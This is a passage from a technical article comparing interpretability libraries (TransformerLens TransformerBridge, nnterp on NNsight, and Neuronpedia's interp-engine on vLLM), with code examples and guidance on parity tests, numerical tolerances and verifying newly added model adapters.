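layers = [i for i, b in enumerate(bridge.blocks) if "attn" in b._modules]
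```

Restricting a script to these blocks can produce misleading results. Suppose a researcher stops the last token from attending to a name in every block on the list, and the model still predicts the name. In Llama, this would suggest that the information reached the last token through other tokens. In a hybrid model, the state-space or linear-attention layers could have carried it there directly.

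### Adapters drafted by AI

At the 3.0 launch, Larson was building a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. By September, the project's instructions for coding agents included a command for this, `/add-model-support`. The instructions require a test that each new adapter's logits match Hugging Face's, and a run of the verification tool. They also forbid agents to invent test results or to dismiss a numerical difference as rounding error without evidence. A TransformerLens commit message for the LG EXAONE 3.5 adapter lists Claude Fable 5 as a co-author and reports logits identical to Hugging Face's.

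People can write adapters without waiting for the project to accept them. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how a separate package can register its own adapters. Version 3 therefore also has a form of the plugins that Meyer suggested in 2024.

Matching logits can't show that an adapter's hooks are correct. For example, an OLMo 2 adapter that left `hook_resid_mid` in its default location would pass a logit test, even though that location is wrong for OLMo 2. Adapters therefore also need tests of their hooks. The adapter for M2M100, Meta's translation model, has a test for its embedding hook. M2M100 multiplies its embeddings by the square root of d_model inside the embedding module, so `embed.hook_out` returns the scaled vectors. In Marian, another family of translation models, the same hook returns the embeddings before scaling.

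## Renaming modules and hooking inference engines

TransformerBridge gives standard names to most parts of a model, down to individual projections. nnterp, which Dumas described in a November 2025 paper, renames only the main modules and leaves their contents as Hugging Face wrote them. interp-engine, which the interpretability platform Neuronpedia released in August 2026, has 34 standard hook points. By default it runs models on vLLM, an engine designed for fast text generation, instead of on Hugging Face's code.

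### Tracing a model with NNsight

nnterp builds on NNsight, a library for reading and changing values inside any PyTorch model. The user opens a block with `model.trace` and writes code as if the model's internal values already existed. The package page for nnsight has an example much like this one:

```python
with model.trace("Marie Curie was born in"):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
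```

NNsight runs these lines in the middle of the forward pass. When GPT-2 finishes block 0, the first line replaces the block's output with zeros, and the later blocks compute on the zeros. When the model finishes block 6, the second line saves the result for use after the trace. The lines have to follow the order of the model's computation, so a script can't access block 6 before block 0.

The first line zeroes the block's output, which in Hugging Face's implementation is the whole residual stream, not just what the block adds. This also removes the token and position embeddings, so every position holds the same vector and GPT-2 makes the same prediction for every prompt.

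*NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes how a researcher can send such an experiment to another computer. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the places in the model where they apply. NDIF, a shared service, keeps large models loaded and runs graphs from many users on them. This helps with models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter.

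NNsight doesn't standardize any names. The code above fails on Llama, where the blocks are at `model.layers` instead of `transformer.h`.

### Common names for the main modules

nnterp's `StandardizedTransformer` class passes NNsight a dictionary of new names for a model's modules. The common names are close to Llama's:

| nnterp | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| embed_tokens | transformer.wte | model.embed_tokens |
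| layers | transformer.h | model.layers |
| self_attn | attn | self_attn |
| mlp | mlp | mlp |
| ln_final | transformer.ln_f | model.norm |
| lm_head | lm_head | lm_head |

Renaming doesn't solve the problem that some modules return a tensor and others a tuple, which also changed between Hugging Face versions. nnterp therefore adds accessors that always give the tensor. `layers_output[5]` is the stream leaving block 5, and there are similar accessors for the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP. This code copies the last token's stream from one prompt to another, and it runs on both GPT-2 and Llama:

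```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")

with model.trace("Marie Curie was born in"):
    saved = model.layers_output[5][:, -1].save()

with model.trace("Albert Einstein was born in"):
    model.layers_output[5][:, -1] = saved
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

The accessors return the inputs and outputs of Hugging Face's modules, so their meaning still depends on where a model places its norms. In Llama, `layers_input[5]`, `attentions_output[5]` and `mlps_output[5]` add up to `layers_output[5]`. This sum doesn't hold in Gemma 2, which normalizes the attention and MLP outputs before adding them to the residual stream. Meta's older OPT models have no single MLP module, so nnterp lets the configuration skip the MLP.

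Queries, single heads and neurons have no common names in nnterp. A researcher can still reach many of them, because the original names keep working. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the input to the attention output projection contains the 32 heads' averaged values joined end to end, with 128 numbers per head. Head 7 occupies numbers 896 to 1,023, so this code silences it:

```python
with model.trace("Marie Curie was born in"):
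    model.layers[5].self_attn.o_proj.input[..., 896:1024] = 0
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

In the smallest GPT-2, the attention output projection is named `c_proj`, and head 7's output occupies positions 448 to 511 of its input vector. The name and positions can differ in other model families, so a study of single heads needs separate code for each family. HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge avoid this by providing the head outputs under one name, `hook_z`.

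Original names can also mislead, since `post_attention_layernorm` is the MLP's input norm in Llama but normalizes attention's output in Gemma 2.

### Finding attention patterns by variable name

The attention pattern is usually a variable inside a function, so renaming modules can't expose it. NNsight has a feature called `source` that gives access to individual operations in a module's forward pass. nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* uses this path for GPT-J:

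```python
attention_module.source.self__attn_0.source.self_attn_dropout_0
```

The path follows Hugging Face's code, where the attention module calls a method named `self._attn`, and that method calls `self.attn_dropout` on the attention pattern. NNsight replaces the dots in these names with underscores and adds a number for each call, starting at 0.

If Hugging Face renamed `_attn`, the path would no longer match any operation and nnterp would raise an error. A new call to `attn_dropout` before the existing one would be harder to notice, because the path would still work but point to the new call.

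The hook usually comes after dropout, which randomly zeroes some attention weights during training and scales up the rest. Dropout does nothing in ordinary inference, so the hook then captures the attention pattern unchanged. In training mode with a dropout rate of 0.1, the surviving weights would be about 1.11 (1/0.9) times as large, and the rows would generally not sum to one.

Because patterns require eager attention, nnterp raises an error if the user sets `enable_attention_probs=True` and also asks for a fused kernel.

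nnterp's *Advanced Features* gives an example that stops block 5 from attending to the first token. It sets the first column of every pattern to zero and divides each row by its new sum. This fails for the first token itself, which can attend only to itself. Its row becomes all zeros, so the division gives NaN. In block 6 every token computes a score with the first token's key, which is now NaN, and the error spreads to the whole prompt. Leaving out the first row fixes the example:

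```python
with model.trace("The cat sat on the mat"):
    pattern = model.attention_probabilities[5]
    pattern[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0
    pattern /= pattern.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

### What the load-time checks can find

nnterp tests a model each time it loads one. Dumas lists four checks:

| Check | Example of an error it would find |
|---|---|
| Outputs have the expected shapes | An accessor that returns one prompt instead of the batch |
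| Each row of the attention pattern sums to one | A hook on the scores instead of the pattern |
| Interventions change the model's output | A hook on a copy that the model never uses |
| Skipping layers preserves causality | A skip that lets later tokens affect earlier ones |

The examples are illustrations. Dumas doesn't define causality for the last check, and nnterp runs the second check only if the user has turned on attention patterns.

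Dumas calls the tests sanity checks, not proof that the mapping is correct. Suppose someone adds a Llama-like model and mistakenly gives `post_attention_layernorm` as the name of the MLP. That module's output has the same shape as the MLP's, and editing it also changes the prediction, so the tests for shape and for an effect on the prediction would both pass. The function that checks attention patterns examines only layer 0 by default, although some models use different attention in later layers.

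nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* names another limit. The model may change the attention pattern after the point where nnterp reads it. A researcher can call `print_source()` to see the surrounding Hugging Face code and check for this.

Some checks need real activations. NNsight can work out shapes without loading the weights, but it can't determine whether a pattern sums to one or whether an edit affects the logits. According to nnterp's *Documentation*, running a model remotely turns off local loading, and nnterp then skips some tests. The largest models, which researchers are most likely to run remotely, may therefore get the weakest checks. One remedy is to test a small model of the same architecture locally first. nnterp has a command for this:

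```
python -m nnterp run_tests --class-names "LlamaForCausalLM"
```

It also warns users if nobody has run its tests with their versions of NNsight and Transformers.

### Model coverage and later additions

The paper gives two different counts of the architecture families nnterp supports, 16 in the abstract and 21 in a later section. The appendix lists 26 Hugging Face model classes, but some belong to the same family, such as two classes for Gemma 3. Attention patterns did not yet work for four of the 26 classes (DBRX, gpt-oss, Qwen2-MoE and StableLM).

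Adding a family can take only a few lines. If nnterp doesn't recognize a model's module names, the user supplies them:

```python
config = RenameConfig(
    layers_name="custom_layers",
    attn_name="custom_attention",
    mlp_name="custom_ffn",
)
model = StandardizedTransformer("your-model-name", rename_config=config)
```

Attention patterns need a short extra class with a path like GPT-J's. A user who doesn't study patterns can leave it out.

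The paper left several features for future work, including access to queries, keys and values, activations inside the MLP, and router logits in mixture-of-experts models. nnterp's documentation from April 2026 lists no accessors for these, but it does include a `remote=True` option for NDIF, which the paper had also listed as future work.

In October 2026, the package page for nnterp 1.3.0 (Dumas, *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*) still listed access to queries, keys and values as a possible addition. Dumas orders the four items on that list by usefulness, with gradient helpers first and this one last. The list also includes support for vLLM once NNsight has it. NNsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, includes a vLLM wrapper, so nnterp could now add that support.

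### Why inference engines are harder to hook

Some projects need activations from billions of tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of 3 billion tokens, whose activations would take about 347 days to collect at 100 tokens per second, or 28 hours at 30,000 tokens per second. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang can reach speeds like this, but their optimizations interfere with ordinary hooks.

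One problem for hooks is that vLLM batches tokens from several requests as they arrive, as *vLLM-Lens* explains. Suppose it processes a ten-token prompt from one user while generating the next token for another. A layer may then receive 11 rows, with no separate axes for prompt and position. The hook code must match each row to its request. If it added a steering vector (one that pushes a model toward some behavior) to all 11 rows, it would change both users' results.

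Splitting a model across GPUs causes another problem because it can change the index of an attention head. With 32 heads on two GPUs, the first GPU might hold heads 0 to 15 and the second heads 16 to 31, so head 20 would have index 4 on the second GPU. An engine can also record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, which skips the Python code where a normal hook would run.

Saved activations also use memory that the engine needs for its key-value cache. For Llama 3 8B, saving the residual stream after each of the 32 blocks for 8,192 tokens takes 2 GiB at two bytes per number, while the key-value cache for the same tokens takes 1 GiB.

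vLLM has had its own way to extract hidden states since version 0.18.0. According to Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, an important use is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. vLLM-Lens, a separate plugin, supports probes and steering on models spread over several GPUs. As vLLM-Lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* notes, adding a new kind of hook means editing the plugin's source code.

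### interp-engine's 34 hook points

Lin (2026), in *Introducing interp-engine*, says that standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. interp-engine adds code to vLLM so that users can read from and write to 34 points during generation. Neuronpedia built it to run the tools on its own website for steering, circuit tracing and displaying activations.

The points have the same names in every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, but some points don't exist in every model. GPT-2, for example, has only one residual stream, so it lacks the points meant for models with several. A visual guide shows where each point lies in a model and provides code for reading it. The guide can also display two architectures together, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

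Even the name "residual stream" is ambiguous in a model with several streams. Suppose a model keeps two streams, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the next layer takes their average, $(0.5, 1)$, as input. A hook for "the residual stream" could reasonably return either stream, both, or the average. A probe trained on the average could produce a different output on either stream alone, so a study of such a model should specify which activations were used.

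Accessing more points can require more GPU memory, so interp-engine has a tool that recommends a GPU for a given model and set of points. In Lin's example, a user wants the stream after each block and the attention points in Qwen 3.6-27B, and picks the fastest mode, which needs more memory. The tool finds the smallest single GPU with enough memory and estimates how many requests it can handle at once.

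Lin gives two figures for interp-engine's speed, both for DeepSeek V4 Flash and both relative to Hugging Face's Transformers:

| Measurement | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Time to complete one demonstration of Jacobian Lens, a Neuronpedia analysis tool | About 7 times faster |
| Throughput | Over 40 times higher |

Both figures can be correct because throughput is the total work an engine completes in a given time. If Transformers processed one request in seven seconds and interp-engine processed six together in one second, each request would finish 7 times faster and throughput would be 42 times higher. Lin doesn't say whether batching explains the difference, and the announcement omits the hardware, prompt length and number of simultaneous requests for both figures. A researcher running one short prompt shouldn't expect a 40-fold gain.

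Neuronpedia also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other interpretability engines and Transformers on more than 50 models. Lin reports that the comparison revealed several incorrect outputs in other engines, which Neuronpedia helped to fix. In the announcement, Lin doesn't name the engines or say how large the errors were. The comparison scripts are in interp-engine's repository, so users can repeat the tests.

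### Four designs compared

| | HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge | nnterp | interp-engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose code runs | TransformerLens's | Mostly Hugging Face's, with TransformerLens's attention code for many models | Hugging Face's | vLLM's by default |
| Internals with standard names | Nearly every step of the block, including scores, heads and neurons | Similar, with fewer in custom attention and mixture-of-experts layers | Inputs and outputs of blocks, attention and MLPs, plus most models' attention patterns | 34 points, including the residual stream and attention |
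| Changes to weights | Folding and centering by default | None unless the user turns on processing | None | Lin describes no folding or centering |
| Adding an architecture | A conversion function, and often new code in the shared class | An adapter, about 40 statements for a close relative of a supported model | Often nothing, otherwise a few module names | Support in vLLM, then code to place the hook points |

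The designs also suit different experiments. Attribution patching needs gradients, which NNsight can compute for any internal value. vLLM is built for inference and doesn't normally compute them, but its speed matters more than gradients when collecting many activations.

Weight processing partly determines whether a result carries over from one library to another. A steering vector found in GPT-2 with nnterp gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding, when added at the same place in a processed HookedTransformer, because LayerNorm removes any difference in the mean. A linear probe reads the stream before any LayerNorm, where the mean can still differ, so it carries over exactly only if its weights sum to zero.

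## Testing whether the standardized model is still the same model

A standardized model can load, run and write fluent text while computing something different from the original. Developers look for such errors with parity tests, which run the same input through the standardized model and a reference implementation and compare the results. The reference is usually Hugging Face's version, so these tests can't find a mistake in Hugging Face's code.

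### Five kinds of test

The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the test compares | An error it finds | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hook points and shapes | A missing module | Swapped halves of a fused gate-and-up matrix |
| Logits on a prompt | The swapped halves | A hook in the wrong place |
| Output of each component | A small error in one attention layer | A hook name that points to the wrong component |
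| Generated tokens | New tokens at the wrong positions | A logit error too small to change the top token |
| Effect of an edit | A hook in the wrong place | Errors at hooks that nobody edits |

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure module* describes tests of the first kind. They check that hooks exist, fire and have compatible shapes, but don't compare any values.

Comparing logits is a much stronger test, because nearly every weight and setting affects them. The prompt still has to exercise the part being tested. For example, a one-token prompt can't reveal a rotary error, and a prompt shorter than the attention window can't reveal that the window is the wrong size.

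Matching logits are weaker evidence for TransformerBridge than for HookedTransformer. When HookedTransformer's logits match Hugging Face's, two separately written programs agree. Where TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own code for a layer, both sides of the comparison use the same code, so a difference of exactly zero shows only that the wrapper hasn't changed the output.

Component tests give each pair of matching parts the same input, so an error in one part doesn't spread to the results for the next. The default tolerance in TransformerLens's *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* is 0.0001. One such test exposed an error in the bridge's version of GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose `rope_interleave` setting makes the code rotate adjacent coordinates together. The bridge's class for latent attention read the setting but never applied it, which put the hooked attention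 off by about 0.005, according to TransformerLens's 2026 commit notes.

The checkpoint that TransformerLens used for verification was a tiny model with random weights. Attention in such models tends to be nearly uniform, so a wrong rotation changes the output little. When the bridge used the wrong pairing for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, its logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. DeepSeek V3 also uses `rope_interleave` by default. Its existing tests passed unchanged after the correction, which suggests that they had never checked the rotation.

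A looser tolerance would have hidden the GLM error. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration` module compares activations at commonly used hooks with a default tolerance of 0.02, four times the size of the error.

Breaking a model on purpose shows whether a test is sensitive enough. FalconMamba, a state-space model, normalizes three projections inside each layer. TransformerLens's test compares the bridge's step-by-step version of this calculation with Hugging Face's and finds a difference of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. When the test hides the norm setting so that the bridge skips the normalization, the difference rises above 10⁻³. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ separates the two cases, while 2 × 10⁻² might not.

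Generating text tests parts that a single forward pass doesn't use, such as the key-value cache. While adding Bamba, IBM's hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, TransformerLens's developers found that hybrid models crashed during generation because the generation loop passed them a cache argument meant for Mamba-1.

Generated tokens, however, are a coarse measure of numerical agreement. If the two highest logits are 20 and 19, no error below 0.5 per logit can change which one is higher. When the top logits are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change the token. The bridge and Hugging Face generated different final tokens for Bamba, even though the bridge's outputs were bit-identical to those of the model it wrapped. The difference came from Hugging Face's own model, whose attention layer's results differ by up to 0.019 depending on whether it uses a cache. That changed the token because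 the top two candidates were only 0.0027 apart. A fair comparison uses the cache on both sides or on neither.

Only the last test checks whether an intervention does what its name implies. nnterp's load-time check that edits change the output is a weak form of it, since an edit in the wrong place usually changes the output too. A stronger version computes the expected result in another way. In GPT-2, silencing head 7 at `hook_z` should have the same effect as deleting that head's rows from the output matrix in a separate Hugging Face copy:

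```python
edited = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    ids, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", silence)])

with torch.no_grad():
    hf.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.weight[448:512] = 0
    expected = hf(ids).logits

print((edited - expected).abs().max())
```

Here `silence` is the earlier function that sets head 7 to zero, and the bridge has raw weights. If the only remaining difference is rounding error, the hook is on the right head in the right layer, and the model uses the edited value.

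### Telling rounding error from a bug

Two correct programs can give slightly different results because they add the same numbers in a different order. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives the largest differences its developers usually see between the bridge and Hugging Face:

| Precision and attention code | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager | 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, SDPA | 0.0005 |
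| bfloat16, eager | 0.01 |

In the first setting, the guide treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious.

The bfloat16 limit suits only small values. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits near 20 either match exactly or differ by more than ten times the limit. Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral can also exceed the usual limits even when the code has no bug, because rounding can change which experts run.

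A small difference may still be a bug. Suppose an adapter uses 10⁻⁵ for a norm's ε instead of 10⁻⁶. If the mean square of the input is 1, the norm's output changes by about 0.0005%, which is easy to mistake for rounding. If the mean square is 0.01, the change is about 0.045%.

The most reliable way to tell rounding error from a wrong formula is to rerun both models in 64-bit precision. Rounding error then falls by about eight orders of magnitude, while the effect of a wrong formula stays the same. A difference of 0.00008 will drop to around 10⁻¹² if it came from rounding and stay at 0.00008 if the adapter has a bug. The drop can be smaller if some of the code converts values back to 32 bits, as Hugging Face's often does for the softmax.

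Growth over layers gives another clue. Rounding error usually builds up gradually, while a mistake in one layer causes a sudden jump there. This loop prints the largest difference after each block except the last:

```python
ref = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)
for i in range(bridge.cfg.n_layers - 1):
    diff = cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post"] - ref.hidden_states[i + 1]
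    print(i, diff.abs().max().item())
```

The loop skips the last block because Hugging Face's final hidden state in GPT-2 and Llama comes after the final norm, so it wouldn't match the block's output even if the adapter were correct.

A difference that grows gradually across layers can still come from a bug, since a wrong normalization ε affects every layer. Rounding errors can also be larger when the values in the residual stream are larger. Near 1,000, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a difference of 0.0001 is less than two rounding steps.

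Once the loop has found the first block that disagrees, the pattern of errors often points to the cause. The guide lists common ones:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values match, but attention output doesn't | Wrong number of key-value heads |
| Queries, keys and values are close, but logits are wrong everywhere | Wrong rotary base or scaling |
| Embeddings already differ | Missing embedding scale, as in Gemma |
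| Attention goes almost entirely to one token | Missing softcap on attention scores |
| Errors appear only after weight processing | Folding or centering that doesn't suit the model |

### Comparing a processed model with the original

Weight processing changes some activations and shifts the logits at each position by a constant, but it leaves the output probabilities the same. Logits of $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$, for example, differ by 1 but both give log-probabilities of −0.13 and −2.13. A parity test for a processed model should therefore compare these:

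```python
new = bridge(ids).log_softmax(-1)
old = hf(ids).logits.log_softmax(-1)
print((new - old).abs().max())
```

Some activations are still comparable after a correction. For GPT-2's residual stream, the correction is to subtract the mean from Hugging Face's hidden state:

```python
old = ref.hidden_states[6]
old = old - old.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
```

This should match `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. Llama's stream needs no correction, because TransformerLens doesn't center it.

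TransformerLens advises developers to test a new adapter with raw weights first. If the raw model matches the Hugging Face version and the processed one doesn't, the fault is in the processing, and developers can find the step that causes it by turning on one at a time.

### Registered and verified models

TransformerLens has a verification tool, `verify_models`, which runs four phases for ordinary text models. The comparisons below come from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, and the pass marks come from its *Model Registry*.

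| Phase | What it measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Raw bridge against Hugging Face | 100% |
| P2 | Raw bridge against raw HookedTransformer, with tests of hooks and gradients | 75%, and matching logits and loss |
| P3 | Processed bridge against processed HookedTransformer | 75%, and matching logits and loss |
| P4 | How readable the generated text is, from its perplexity under GPT-2 Medium | None, but a score below 50% adds a note |

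Many newer models have no HookedTransformer version. For these, P2 and P3 can use results saved from Hugging Face's model in P1.

A model can be verified without passing every test. EXAONE 4.0, for example, was verified with a P2 score of 92.3%. An adapter can also skip phases that don't suit its architecture. The adapter for Microsoft's BitNet skips P3 because the model's extra norms are incompatible with HookedTransformer's form of weight processing.

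P4 is the hardest score to interpret. The translation model M2M100 scored 38.6%, even though TransformerLens's developers found that the bridge generated exactly the same tokens as Hugging Face's model. M2M100 needs a token that names the target language, which the test doesn't supply. With that token, the model translated correctly. Florence-2, a Microsoft model that describes images, scored zero because it stops immediately when given ordinary text.

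A model with a higher score can also have a bug. TransformerLens warns that a small model scoring well below 100% in P4 may have a missing scale factor or a tokenizer error, even if it counts as verified. Running Hugging Face's model on the same prompt helps to locate the problem. In June 2026, a new adapter for a 31-billion-parameter model produced loops such as "image image image", and a code reviewer asked for this comparison (TransformerLens, 2026). If Hugging Face's model produced coherent text, the bug would be in the bridge. If both produced loops, the generation settings would be the likely cause.

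Registration is a much weaker check than verification. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, a model enters the registry when the architecture name in its configuration matches an adapter, without anyone having to load the model. By default, the verification tool then selects the ten most downloaded unverified models of each architecture.

Large models often stay unverified because the comparisons need up to two copies of the model in memory, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*. For a model with 100 billion parameters, two copies take about 800 GB at 32 bits per parameter. TransformerLens therefore registered MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.7-Flash and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-MoE as unverified, after testing each adapter on a tiny model with the same architecture.

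Stand-ins test the module names and most of the code, but they can miss errors that depend on trained weights. If an adapter omits a softcap of 50, the test still passes on a stand-in whose attention scores never exceed 0.5, because the cap would change those scores by less than 0.00002. The same omission would distort every large score in the full model. A stand-in's configuration may also lack features that the full model uses, such as scaled-down rotary frequencies.

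Some test failures come from defects in the stand-in models themselves. The one for Llama 4 contained uninitialized expert weights and returned NaN even in Hugging Face's code, so the developers replaced those weights before testing, according to TransformerLens's commit notes. Other stand-ins reveal bugs that don't show up in full models. Seed-OSS's stand-in has a dropout rate of 0.1, and its results changed from run to run because the bridge's wrappers had been stuck in training mode. This bug has no visible effect in models with a dropout rate of zero.

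### When Hugging Face's code changes

A wrapped model can pass every test and then change when the user updates Transformers. Version 4.54, for example, made Qwen and Llama layers return a tensor instead of a tuple. Suppose a script runs eight prompts at once and removes a block's output with `output[0][:] = 0`. Since `output[0]` now selects only the first prompt, the other seven run normally. The measured average effect of removing the block falls to about an eighth of its true size, and no error appears. Dumas reports that nnterp's load-time checks caught the change on the first day.

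Version 5 moved settings as well as outputs. The fraction of each head's dimensions that rotates used to be stored in `rotary_pct` and is now stored in `partial_rotary_factor`, inside `rope_parameters`. Code that looked for the old field and defaulted to 1 when it was missing would rotate all 64 dimensions of a head in which only 16 should rotate.

The router's scores also changed shape. They now cover only the selected experts, so each token in OLMoE has 8 scores instead of 64. Column 3 used to hold the score for expert 3, but now holds the score for whichever expert is fourth in that token's list. A script that reads column 3 to get expert 3's score still runs, but it may read a different expert's score.

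TransformerLens updated its code for both changes, but according to its instructions for contributors, "every minor HF release can break adapter component-mappings". The package requires Transformers 5.4.0 or later and sets no upper limit, so a new installation may include a release that nobody has tested with it. The format for verification records, in the *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verification* module, has a field for the TransformerLens version but none for the Transformers version, although Transformers does most of the computation.

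HookedTransformer reimplements the forward pass, so changes to Hugging Face's forward pass don't affect it, although settings that Hugging Face moves can still affect how it loads a model. The weakness of reimplementation is that an error in HookedTransformer's own code stays until someone finds it, as happened with Llama's rotary settings. HookedTransformer also gets less testing now, because TransformerLens has quarantined its end-to-end tests.

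Pinning the package versions removes most of the risk in wrapping, since the experiment then runs the same code that passed the tests. It doesn't correct a reimplementation that was wrong from the start. Wrapping is therefore safer for a study that records its versions and repeats the tests after each update, especially for models with unusual attention or routing.

### Checking a newly added model

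1. Fix and record the versions of Transformers, PyTorch and the interpretability library.
2. Load the standardized model and a separate Hugging Face copy in 32-bit precision, with eager attention and raw weights. Run one prompt twice through the standardized model. The results should be identical, since dropout should be off.
3. Compare logits on one token, then on five to ten tokens, then on a prompt longer than any attention window.
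4. If the difference reaches 0.0001, repeat the comparison in 64-bit precision. If it doesn't shrink, find the first block where the two models disagree and compare the parts of that block.
5. Generate about 20 tokens with both models, always taking the most likely token and using the cache in both. If a token differs, check how close the top two logits were.
6. At each hook the study will use, make an edit whose result can be computed in another way, and compare the two.
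7. If the study needs processed weights, turn processing on and compare log-probabilities.
8. If the full model doesn't fit in memory, run these steps on a small model of the same architecture and compare the two configurations field by field. Then load the first few layers of the full model in both systems and repeat steps 3 and 4, so that at least some of the trained weights go through the test.
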